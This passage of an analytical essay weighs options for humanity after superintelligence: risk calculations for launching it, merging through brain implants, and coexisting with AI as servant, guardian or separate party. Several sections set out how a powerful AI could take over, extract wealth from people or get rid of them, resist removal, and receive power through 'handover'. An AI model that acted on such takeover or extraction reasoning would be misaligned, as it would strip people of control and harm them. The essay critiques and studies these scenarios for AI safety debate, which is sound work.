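Bostrom hasn't answered him in that discussion, but he did respond when Kulveit raised a related point. He said that a patient makes the final decision about surgery and can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. Similarly, people can study the best time to launch without settling who should choose it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the comparison is flawed because a patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life. Launching superintelligence would be more like operating on everyone at once, including children, healthy people and people who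 had refused.

Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of promoting a reckless policy while keeping deniability by saying that he is only exploring one ethical view. Bostrom does state the limits of his analysis and says that it doesn't support any particular policy on its own. But he often leaves those limits out when he states his conclusions. In the version on his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that our life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The LessWrong version has "becomes plausible" instead, which is easier to defend.

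### Who would get the extra years

Bostrom assumes in his calculations that everyone gets 1,400 years of life if the launch succeeds. A LessWrong commenter suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might get those years. In that case, average life expectancy would rise by about 0.0005 years, and the highest risk worth taking under the now-or-never test would be about one in 80,000.

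The test is much less sensitive to milder inequality. If half the world's people got 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, the limit would be 94 percent. It would be 77 percent if one person in ten benefited, and 25 percent if one in a hundred did. But using averages has a weakness, because in the last case 99 percent of people would be risking their lives for a benefit that went to somebody else.

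Another commenter sharpened the problem by citing a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk stand for the expected share of people who die. The test would then justify killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that killing people deliberately may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. The commenter thought that, for anyone who cared about future generations, gambling with everyone's life was even worse than the certain killing, since it might leave no survivors to have children.

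Death is also the worst possible result in the model. Some readers worried that a few powerful people might control the superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If such a life were as bad as an ordinary life is good, and lasted just as long, a 10 percent chance of it would cancel out a 10 percent chance of success.

### Whether the medicine would work

The 97 percent limit depends on superintelligence almost abolishing ageing. If it instead cut deaths from every cause by 95 percent but left ageing alone, people would have roughly 75 years left instead of 40, and the limit would fall to 47 percent. If the risk started at 50 percent and fell by 10 percent a year, the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 16.

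Uncertainty about the medicine matters less than it may seem. If a successful launch had only a one in ten chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, and otherwise left them with 40, the limit on acceptable risk would be 77 percent. The possible gain is so large that it makes up most of the average even when it is unlikely. Someone who thinks extra centuries are worth much less than the first few decades should give that gain less weight.

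People might also live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if we became confident that ordinary medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching superintelligence, because most people could expect to survive the wait and there would be much more time for safety research. A commenter complained that Bostrom carefully models eight schedules of safety research but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is.

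Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but says it has been slow so far. He hopes AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and sees this as another reason to pause late rather than early. Aguirre hopes for much the same medical progress from Tool AI, but draws the opposite conclusion about AGI. If narrow systems could slow ageing, the patient in Bostrom's comparison would have a safer treatment and much less reason to choose surgery.

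### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2024) studies a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma*. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner can use AI to speed up economic growth, but every year of using it carries the same risk of extinction, so the planner has to decide how long to continue. In Bostrom's own model, the main danger comes all at once, and the decision is when to face it.

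Jones finds that the acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Suppose, in an invented example, that each doubling of income adds a tenth of today's value to a year of life. After ten doublings, people are about a thousand times richer and a year of life is worth twice as much. A planner who cared only about the average result would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to get there. Now suppose the first doubling still adds a tenth, but each later doubling adds half as much as the one before. However rich people become, a year of life is worth at most 1.2 times what it is today, so the planner should accept a risk of no more than about 17 percent.

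People who already live comfortably therefore have little reason to risk everything for more wealth. But Jones also finds that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers death rates. This is because another decade in good health may be worth nearly as much as the one before, while additional wealth, such as a tenth car, adds very little to a life.

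## The case for merging with AI

Advocates of merging want people to become part of superintelligence by joining their minds with AI, through close everyday use, brain implants or machines that replace brain functions. People who want to build superintelligence soon and people who want to wait mostly picture it as something separate from humanity.

The best-known version of the argument comes from Altman (2017), in *The Merge*, a blog post he wrote two years after helping to found OpenAI. He argued that two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, so people and AI should be on the same team. Otherwise humanity might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" (quoted by the philosopher Émile Torres in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, 2026). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. Altman wrote that most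 guesses in Silicon Valley put the merger between 2025 and 2075.

Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, thinks people could live in symbiosis with AI if they could exchange information with it fast enough, and that fingers are much too slow. Ray Kurzweil's reasons are more optimistic. When he joined a brain-interface start-up in September 2026, he said that "the whole point of humans is to go to greater frontiers" (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). He regards the smartphone as a barrier between people and the power of AI, and wants to merge AI with the brain.

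Nobody knows how to give a machine human values reliably. Chalmers argued that merging could avoid this problem, because a superintelligence that began as an enhanced person would probably have those values from the start. This is attractive, but many people with human values have done terrible things with far less power than a superintelligence would have.

All these arguments depend on the merger happening in time. If superintelligence arrives while brain interfaces are still being tested on animals, people will be asking to join something already much stronger than they are. In *We're not in the merge*, a same-day reply to Altman, Hudson (2017) objected that the plan "assumes the machines will want to bring us with them". Advocates could answer that a safe superintelligence would help to build the interfaces. But people wouldn't need to merge with a safe superintelligence to survive, and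 it would be especially dangerous to give an unsafe one direct access to their brains.

### Three ways to merge

The mildest way to merge with AI is to use AI assistants constantly, and hundreds of millions of people have already started. They give the AI questions and tasks and decide what to do next, but after a while they stop practising whatever it does well and plan their work around its help. Altman has suggested that the merge might begin with people becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". Torres thinks students who rely on AI for coursework are merging with it too, and that suddenly losing it might feel like a recoverable brain injury.

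Torres once asked a class of 350 students whether they knew a classmate who had used a chatbot to write an entire assignment. Two-thirds raised their hands, but they could all have been thinking of the same few people, so the result is less alarming than it sounds.

The second method is a brain–computer interface (BCI), a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. *The Merge*, a cover story for *Life* by the journalist Ashlee Vance, describes how Neuralink's version works. A surgeon removes a disc of skull, and a robot sews fine threads covered in electrodes into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. When the user tries to move, or imagines moving, nearby neurons fire and the electrodes pick up the activity. Software that has learned which patterns of activity go with which movements then moves a cursor on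 a screen.

These devices exist only in clinical trials. Sending signals into the brain is cruder. Doctors use electrical stimulation to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and researchers have used it to give the user of a robotic arm a sense of touch. Nobody has used it to put a fact or an idea into someone's head.

The third method is to replace the brain's functions with machines, perhaps until nothing biological remains. Chalmers describes a gradual version, in which a tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to imitate it and takes over its connections. Other devices then replace the remaining neurons one by one, until a computer does all the brain's work. A quicker version is to preserve a dead brain, cut it into thin slices, scan them and rebuild its structure as a program. Either process would count as uploading. Whether the result would still be the same person is a separate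 question.

Nobody has uploaded a human being by either route. The nearest existing technologies are aids such as cochlear implants, which bypass damaged parts of the ear and stimulate the hearing nerve. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded, and Torres reports that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have it done when he dies.

Storing an uploaded brain would probably be easy compared with measuring all its synapses, the connections between neurons, and knowing what else about a living neuron the program has to copy. A brain has about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. Recording the strength of each one at 5 bits would take about 60 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Adding the address of the neuron at the other end would take roughly another 37 bits per synapse, bringing the total to about 500 terabytes, which a single cabinet in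 a data centre can hold.

### What implants can do so far

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes. Its first user, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received it in January 2024. About 870 of his electrodes stopped working when the implant's threads pulled free. Engineers retuned the software for the 150 or so that were left, and according to the website Live in the Future, he then did better than before. In the second user, about 400 electrodes (39 percent) worked, Popular Science reported in *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

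Neuralink's trials have since grown to 21 participants in January 2026 and 26 by June, though the June figure comes from a social media post that Basenor repeats in *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026). Participants use computers and phones, and some control robotic arms. One participant, Nick, reached more than 10 bits a second with his cursor in his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), while able-bodied people usually manage 8 to 10 with a mouse. He has also fed himself with a robotic arm.

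Neuralink has also begun to restore speech. Kenneth Shock has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually destroys the nerves that control movement, and can no longer speak. In September 2026, Neuralink released footage of him telling his partner "I love you" through the implant, as The News International reported in *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026).

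A month later, the company connected him to Grok, the AI assistant from Musk's AI business. He imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task. The implant's software turns this into a command, and a Grok agent carries it out on his computer. In the demonstration, the agent opened YouTube. He also phoned his wife for the first time in seven years, according to *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

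*Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*, from Mass General Brigham, describes another trial, in which two paralysed people typed by attempting to move their fingers. Each letter on a keyboard corresponded to a finger and a position, such as up or curled, and a language model corrected the output. The faster participant reached 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6 percent of words.

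These medical uses don't show that a healthy person would gain anything from an implant. Arbaugh used to control a screen with a stick in his mouth, so an implant that matched an ordinary mouse was an enormous improvement for him. Someone who can already use a mouse would gain little or nothing from the same brain surgery.

Two start-ups hope to reach healthy people by avoiding that kind of surgery. Altman co-founded one of them, Merge Labs, which raised $252 million in January 2026 from OpenAI and others. It plans to use ultrasound, which can travel many centimetres into the brain, while today's electrodes go in a few millimetres. The company would first put specially designed proteins into neurons, probably by gene therapy. The proteins would make the neurons' activity easier to detect with ultrasound, and software would work out from the signals what the brain was doing. The first devices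 might sit just under the skull, and later ones outside the head.

Most of this doesn't exist yet in a usable form. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* points out that no current gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and that a dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Ultrasound can distinguish details only down to about a tenth of a millimetre across, and a cube of cortex that size contains dozens of neurons. Alex Blania, one of the founders of Merge Labs, says the work will probably take many years. The company will start with medical trials, but its founders say they are designing something they would want to use themselves.

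Kurzweil joined the other start-up, Subsense, as an adviser. Its users would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Once these reached the brain, magnetic coils in a cap would direct them to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The cap Subsense showed at Kurzweil's announcement was a non-working mock-up. The company has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice.

Neither start-up has given any reason to think that healthy people will have its product by the early 2030s, when Altman thinks superintelligence might arrive.

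### Ten bits a second

Musk's argument assumes that people think much faster than they can type or speak. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), concludes that they don't. It estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

Zheng and Meister's simplest example is an expert typist, who produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit on average, so the typist's output is about 10 bits a second. Many other activities give similar results. A champion who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits a second, and professional players of the video game *StarCraft* manage about 10. These estimates are rough, and those for reading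 range from 28 to 45, but Zheng and Meister find none above 50 credible. The senses collect something like a billion bits a second, nearly all of which the brain discards.

Blindfolded Rubik's cube solving offers a test of whether the hands slow the mind down. Solvers study the cube first and then solve it from memory. In a record solve of 12.78 seconds, the studying took about 5.5. A perfect interface that needed no hand movements would therefore have made the solver a little more than twice as fast. That would be useful, but in 2024 Musk was hoping for 100 or even 1,000 bits a second. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second, a rate that a telephone can already handle.

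By comparison, a language model might write 100 tokens a second, each a piece of text about four characters long. If each character carries one bit, as with the typist, the model produces about 400 bits a second.

| Activity | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Expert typing | 10 | Zheng and Meister |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Zheng and Meister |
| Able-bodied people using a mouse | 8–10 | Tesla North |
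| Neuralink cursor, one participant | Over 10 | Tesla North |
| Implant for speech, 62 words a minute | About 5 | Calculated from Zheng and Meister |
| Implant for typing, 22 words a minute | About 2 | Calculated from Mass General Brigham |
| Language model, 100 tokens a second | About 400 | Illustrative assumption |

The cursor figures come from tests of how quickly people can hit targets on a screen, so they are only roughly comparable with the figures for text. One copy of the model writes about 40 times as fast as the typist and about ten times as fast as anyone can read, and a company can run thousands of copies at once.

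One weakness of this comparison is that bits don't measure importance. A model can produce 400 bits of rubbish a second, while a president who answers yes or no to a proposed attack conveys only one bit. People could therefore control a much faster system with very few bits if they understood what they were deciding. Aguirre's chief executive approves advice that is too complicated to check, and a faster way to approve it wouldn't make it easier to understand.

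Another objection is that all these measurements involve the body, and people may have a faster stream of thoughts that they never express. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) accepts that this is an open question but doubts that reading those thoughts would help much. The brain prepares many words and movements that it then abandons, so a device that reads more of this activity also picks up more that the user never meant to say. The user then has to confirm which parts were intended, because nobody else can.

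Matt Angle, who runs the implant company Paradromics, has a commercial interest but makes a good point about electrodes in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He compares an implant to a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture of a number plate even though the number is only a few characters long. Likewise, an implant may have to record a great deal of brain activity to work out one simple intention. This explains why his company advertises a device that can carry over 200 bits a second, a figure that measures what the hardware can transmit, not how fast anyone can express themselves.

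Angle also argues that people want more from an interface than efficiency, since telling a robot to play golf for you isn't as much fun as playing. That is a strong argument for giving paralysed people rich control over their own movements, but it has little to do with keeping up with superintelligence.

Linking the implant to Grok suggests a way around the limit. Moving a cursor to complete a task can take dozens of small commands, whereas an agent needs only one sentence. 凤凰网 concludes that an agent lets each thought accomplish more without more electrodes. But an agent also lets a spoken sentence accomplish more, so better agents make the implant less necessary for a healthy person.

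Faster input might help people learn, within limits. Jiang gives the example of piano playing, which depends on the player's hands, muscles and hearing as well as their brain. Copying a pianist's brain activity into someone else's brain would not give that person the skill, because their fingers are different and they would still have to practise. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could one day write facts or abstract ideas into the brain.

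If Zheng and Meister are roughly right, the brain is the slow part of the system. A better connection to a computer wouldn't change that, so people could match a superintelligence's speed only by replacing or adding to the parts of the brain that do the thinking. This would be the third method, the one furthest from existing.

### People plus AI against AI alone

Someone who merges with AI by using an assistant doesn't have to think faster if their judgement improves what the AI does. Researchers have tested whether it does by comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same tasks.

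In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published the first large summary of these experiments. It combined 106 experiments, most of them with older kinds of AI than language models. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, so the average person with AI outperformed about 74 percent of people without it. But the combination did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

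*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the performance of human-AI teams depended heavily on which member was stronger. Teams performed 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Language models might have changed this, so the same three researchers repeated the work with newer studies. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read papers, and included 420, all on generative AI. People again did better with AI than without it, by 0.53, but the combination still did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. The second result comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. The studies also had to pass peer review, which takes time, so few of them can have tested the models of late 2026.

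There are exceptions. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed the answers of 667 people to multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people got 55.5 percent right and OpenAI's GPT-4o got 71 percent. People who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either did alone. A much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 39 percent but still improved people's results by about 16 percentage points.

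The people improved even on questions that the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't simply copying it. Riedl and Weidmann also looked at an older experiment in which people received fixed advice from an AI and couldn't ask it anything. On every question where that AI was wrong, people did worse with its advice than without it. Conversation seems to explain the difference, perhaps because it gave people a chance to notice mistakes.

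Some people were also better than others at working with AI, and they weren't always the ones who did best alone. They were better at judging what information the AI had and what it still needed. This counts somewhat against Musk's argument, because it suggests that working well with AI depends more on understanding it than on having a fast connection to it.

It also helps if the AI's confidence indicates when it is likely to be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2025 experiment, used several AIs that were each right 66 percent of the time. It found that participants were more likely to do better than either they or the AI did alone when the AI's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, since they could then tell when to overrule it.

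The better an AI gets, the harder it is for a person to improve its decisions by overruling it. Suppose an AI is right 95 percent of the time, and a person who is right 70 percent of the time overrules it in one case out of ten. If the person chooses those cases at random, the team is right only 92.5 percent of the time. To improve on the AI, the person has to be right more often than it is in the cases where they disagree. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won a chess tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. Today, overruling the best chess programs nearly always makes their play worse.

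Riedl and Weidmann's participants could add something to GPT-4o's work because the model, now more than two years old, got 29 percent of the questions wrong. Unless people still had some special knowledge that a superintelligence lacked, they would mostly add mistakes to its work.

That removes better performance as a reason to merge with AI by using assistants, but people might still hope to keep some control. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that it is hard to see how humanity could keep its collective grasp on the world without some fusion of people and machines. People might reasonably accept somewhat worse decisions so that they can make them themselves. A company or an army with rivals would find that harder.

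### Pressure to merge

If merging worked, people who refused might be unable to compete, even though most advocates describe it as voluntary. Bloomberg Law's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes investors who expect people to be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains.

Competition could push people into getting brain implants even if no law required it. If a hundred equally good candidates apply for ten jobs, each has a one in ten chance. The first ten to get an implant that makes them better at the work would take all the jobs, so the others would get one too. Once all hundred had the implant, each would again have a one in ten chance, but only after having brain surgery. They might do the work better than before, which is a benefit, but few of them would have chosen the operation freely.

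Torres is the harshest critic of merging with AI. They argue that it would go ahead "whether you and I want this or not", and quote Kurzweil's warning that anyone who declines to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". They also ask who would own the computers that run uploaded minds. Torres thinks the very rich want to upload themselves to escape a world they are destroying, and would never let everyone else join them.

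Critics complain that merging with AI would be exclusive and that it would be compulsory. Both could be true at different times. Early users might be rich and gain a lead, and everyone else would then have to catch up on whatever terms the sellers offered. The complaints are harder to reconcile at any one time, because a company that forces its product on everybody is not keeping it for billionaires, and Merge Labs says it wants as many people as possible to use its technology.

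Torres goes too far in claiming that, by Altman's own account, most people will end up enslaved and then eliminated. The quotations show that Altman fears a conflict between people and AI and sees merging as the way to avoid it. In May 2026 he also wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not replace them. Torres doesn't believe him, but the quotations don't contain the admission that Torres attributes to Altman.

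In its commentary *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, finds it odd that people describe merging with AI both as a contest humanity might lose and as fate. Advocates who call the merge inevitable can hardly also present it as everyone's free choice.

People already face considerable pressure to use AI assistants. Torres reports that one student said nearly everyone in his pre-medical class used AI for most of their coursework because it gave them more time for internships. A student who refused would have less time for the same internships. People currently face no comparable pressure to get an implant, since no implant offers a healthy person any advantage.

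The experiments on human–AI teams suggest that the pressure to merge might not last, either. An employer gains from hiring a person with AI only while that person adds something to what the AI can do alone. After that, the employer can save the salary by using only the AI. Competition would then push people out of work, whether or not they had an implant, and they would no longer be under pressure to merge. Only people whose own thinking had become as good as the AI's could still compete, and no existing implant does anything like that.

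People can stop using an assistant, although it may be painful if they have forgotten how to work without one. Removing an implant takes another operation, and someone who had replaced part of their brain might have nothing to go back to. They would also depend on the manufacturer for repairs and updates for the rest of their life. Some blind people received implants meant to restore some of their sight, and Zheng and Meister report that the main companies behind the technology have since gone out of business, leaving their patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

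## The case for living alongside a stronger AI

People who don't want to merge with AI could live alongside it. Coexistence means that humans continue as a distinct kind of being in a world that also contains superintelligence. Nobody would need brain surgery, but AI would be much more capable than people, so a lot would depend on who held power. People might keep control and have AI serve them, a benevolent AI might govern and protect them, or people and AI might deal with each other as parties with separate interests.

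### AI as a servant

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, proposes keeping people in control by building AI that is "subordinate" and "controllable". Most of these systems would be built for particular fields, with limits on what they can do by themselves. His best argument is that people mainly want superintelligence to solve specific problems, and a system that solves one problem doesn't need broad abilities or much freedom to act. For example, Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85 percent of a set of very difficult medical cases, while doctors solved about 20 percent. A system like that could outperform every doctor without having the means to take over a country.

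A system that is superhuman only at diagnosis isn't a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, so this part of the plan is close to Aguirre's Tool AI. But Suleyman also wants everyone to have an AI companion that helps them learn, act and get things done, and such a companion needs breadth and some independence. The web page for Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* advertises a general reasoning model and a coding agent alongside narrower tools for transcription and images.

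Suleyman acknowledges that control would be hard. An AI that keeps improving would need to be contained and aligned "constantly, in perpetuity", and every company and government would have to do this. He says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how they could guarantee it. He also thinks less safe systems might develop faster. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. That is admirable, but the company could lose customers as a result.

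In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its future models, which Suleyman described as a constitution of sorts (Reuters, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). Two of its rules are that a model must accept being shut down and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules to finish it (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026).

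Those rules address the persistence that worries MIRI, but writing a rule down doesn't ensure that a model will follow it. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) also notes that the draft covers only Microsoft's in-house models. An obedient superintelligence would also give enormous power to whoever was entitled to give it orders.

### AI as a guardian

Supporters of a benevolent AI ruler can argue that a superintelligence with good values could refuse a dictator's orders, stop wars and prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival. It also wouldn't have to wait for human approval. An AI that needs approval for every important step can only work as fast as its supervisors, so a competitor without that rule would get ahead of it.

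People in the AI world call this plan "handover". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reluctantly reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks the alternatives people suggest are either worse than handover or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligence, so his argument supports a ban as much as it supports handover.

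It isn't clear how many people support handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community does. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, mentions a 2023 Anthropic slide about an imagined "utopia ruled by God in a box". Amodei has since denied that he or Anthropic favours handover. Williams doubts him, citing Amodei's essays and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

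### Whether a kind guardian would be enough

Teslo mainly objects that people would lose their say over the future even if the guardian treated them well. She asks what democracy could mean under such a guardian, and when most of humanity is supposed to have agreed to the arrangement. She also doubts that anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent.

Noema's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* explains that the word "autonomy" originally referred to a city's ability to make its own laws. A guardian AI might leave people free to choose their work, friends and religion, but they would lack autonomy in this sense if they had no part in deciding the rules they lived under.

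One reply is that most people have almost no influence over the world now, since a single vote among a hundred million hardly ever changes anything. But those voters can remove a government together, and they couldn't remove an AI guardian much stronger than they were. If they could remove it, they would still be in control, at least until the AI talked them out of using their power.

A better reply is that a benevolent AI would care about people's wish to govern themselves. It might prevent only wars, plagues and dangerous new AI, and leave everything else to parliaments and courts. Many people would find that much easier to accept than an AI that ran the whole world. But the AI would still decide what counted as dangerous, and a broad enough definition could cover nearly everything.

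In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested a standard for such an AI, which he called humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. A good future under an AI's control would require at least three things:

- The AI would have to value people for their own sake, because they would no longer be useful to it.
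- It would have to keep improving its understanding of what people want as knowledge and technology changed.
- It could never put its own power ahead of their interests, even though more power would help it achieve almost any goal.

Nobody knows how to guarantee any of these. The standard might also rule out a permanent guardian, because people go to great lengths to keep control of their own lives. If they would still want that control after learning more and thinking it over, an AI that did what they wanted would have to give power back.

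People would also find it very hard to tell whether the AI was meeting the standard. Whenever they objected to a decision, it could answer that they would agree if they understood more. That might be true, but an AI that cared nothing for them could give the same answer.

Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI company who considers rule by AI much better than his greatest fear, that everyone dies. Most people would surely agree. But that is a good reason to accept an AI guardian only if those are the only two choices, and the employee takes for granted that nobody can stop superintelligence.

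### AI as a separate party

The remaining possibility is that people and AI each pursue their own interests and make agreements with each other. An AI that could own property and sign contracts would have a lawful way to get what it wanted, so it would have less reason to deceive people or fight them, and it would have something to lose if it broke the law.

Governments could set this up by making AI a legal person, as they have done with companies, Indian temples and a river in New Zealand. Chesterman (2026) argues in *From Slaves to Synths?* that most legal systems could do so today but shouldn't. If a driverless car were legally responsible for its own accidents, its manufacturer could tell the victims to sue the car, which owns nothing. Giving the car money would let victims collect damages, but the manufacturer might still use the car's legal status to avoid blame. Unlike an AI, a company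 is made up of people, so a court can usually trace its actions to somebody.

Laws protect people only while governments can enforce them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) asks what would happen if governments couldn't. He assumes an AI that doesn't care about people at all but wants something they produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. He argues that even this AI might leave them a lot.

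An invented example shows why. Suppose people produce 100 units a year when they keep everything, and 100(1 − t) when the AI takes a share t, because they work less as they keep less. The AI then gets

100t(1 − t)

| Share the AI takes | People produce | AI gets | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The AI does best by taking half of what people produce. If it takes more, production falls so much that the AI ends up with less. The best share depends on how people respond, and would be higher than half if they kept working hard for very little.

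The economist Mancur Olson used this reasoning to explain why a secure dictator may rule less destructively than a passing bandit. Thompson applies it to AI by imagining people's protections being removed one at a time.

**Punishment.** At first, governments can punish an AI that steals. This deters the AI only if it believes they would carry out the punishment, which requires the theft to hurt people more than the punishment would. The threat therefore becomes less credible as people rely more on the AI. Suppose a theft does people 10 units of harm, but switching off the AI would do them 50 because it also runs the power grid. They would probably put up with the theft, and the AI would know that.

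**People can leave.** Next, suppose no government can punish the AI, but there are several equally strong AIs and people can move between them. If a neighbouring AI takes only 30 percent, people there produce 70 units and keep 49, almost twice what they would keep if an AI took half. An AI that takes too much therefore loses people to its neighbours. This protection would disappear if the AIs agreed not to compete, or if one became much stronger than the rest.

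**Patience.** Now a single AI rules and nobody can leave. It can take a moderate share every year, or seize everything once and get much less afterwards. Thompson's condition for restraint is

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the AI gets by seizing everything, T is what it takes each year if it holds back, and s is what it gets each year after a seizure. The discount factor δ measures the AI's patience. With a δ of 0.9, it values a unit next year as much as 0.9 units now. In the example, people who expect to lose half produce 50 units, so S is 50 and T is 25. If they produce nothing after a seizure, s is zero, and the AI holds back as long as δ is at least one half.

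Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He therefore warns that training AI to care only about the short term could make a powerful AI more predatory. Some safety researchers recommend such training to discourage AI from seeking power.

But a long-lived AI wouldn't necessarily be patient. If it could more than double its resources every year by investing them, it would do better to seize all 50 units at once. An AI that expected its developers to replace it next month would also have little reason to wait.

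**Payment in advance.** In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it gains nothing by keeping people productive. People can respond by making only what they need to live. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it has to pay first and collect later. Thompson borrows this idea from economist Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If the zinc is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 8, it will pay as long as the delay cuts the zinc's value by no more than a fifth.

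Thompson says people are worse off in each case than in the one before, but his own figures don't support this for the last case, where people are paid in advance. They do as well as they would in ordinary trade, and better than people who lose part of their output every year. The more serious problem is that people paid in advance need to be able to refuse to work, and Thompson doesn't explain why such a powerful AI couldn't force them.

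He does consider slavery by a patient AI, and argues that the AI would provide food, healthcare and education if these made people more productive. That is true only while replacing people costs more than looking after them. Caribbean sugar planters also profited from enslaved people's work, and many worked people to death because they could buy others.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if punishment, escape and patience all fail. His model is a useful correction to the idea that a powerful AI with the wrong goals would necessarily take everything. But even where the model holds, people can end up with very little, and an AI that keeps them alive for what they produce may have no use for children, the old or the sick.

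### If AI doesn't need what people produce

The model depends on people producing something the AI can't get more cheaply without them. Thompson relies on comparative advantage, and expects the AI to leave mining to people so it can use its computing power for harder problems. The horses in MIRI's example also had a comparative advantage, until keeping them cost more than they were worth.

In the example, the AI gets at most 25 units a year from people. Suppose its robots could produce 40 units from the same land, energy and minerals. The AI would then gain 15 units a year by getting rid of the people. If it lost 100 units in doing so, it would make up the loss in about seven years. A patient AI would therefore be more likely to do it than an impatient one, even though patience protects people in Thompson's model.

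Thompson deals only briefly with an AI that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to steal from them but might still harm them, for example through pollution, and he suggests that they could pay it to stop. It is hard to see what they could offer, since an AI that needs nothing from them has no reason to accept payment, and one that wants their land can take it.

Agreements are therefore most likely to work early, while AI still needs people to build its chips and run its power stations. People could use that time to get promises, but they would need a way to enforce them later.

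### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power and without anyone deciding to hand it over. In their view, economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. If AI could do everything people now do for them, the institutions could neglect people and still thrive.

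A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that doesn't. As firms do this, people earn less in wages, and their spending has less effect on what firms produce. If the economy grew tenfold while people's share of the spending fell from 100 to 20 percent, they would have twice as much money, but four-fifths of the economy would serve something else. If that other spending made land and electricity ten times as expensive, people could afford only a fifth as much of them as before.

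Culture has always needed people to create it and pass it on, so a way of life that killed its followers tended to die out with them. AI could write books, choose what people see and provide much of their company. Ideas could then spread because they suited AI systems or held people's attention, even if they did people a lot of harm.

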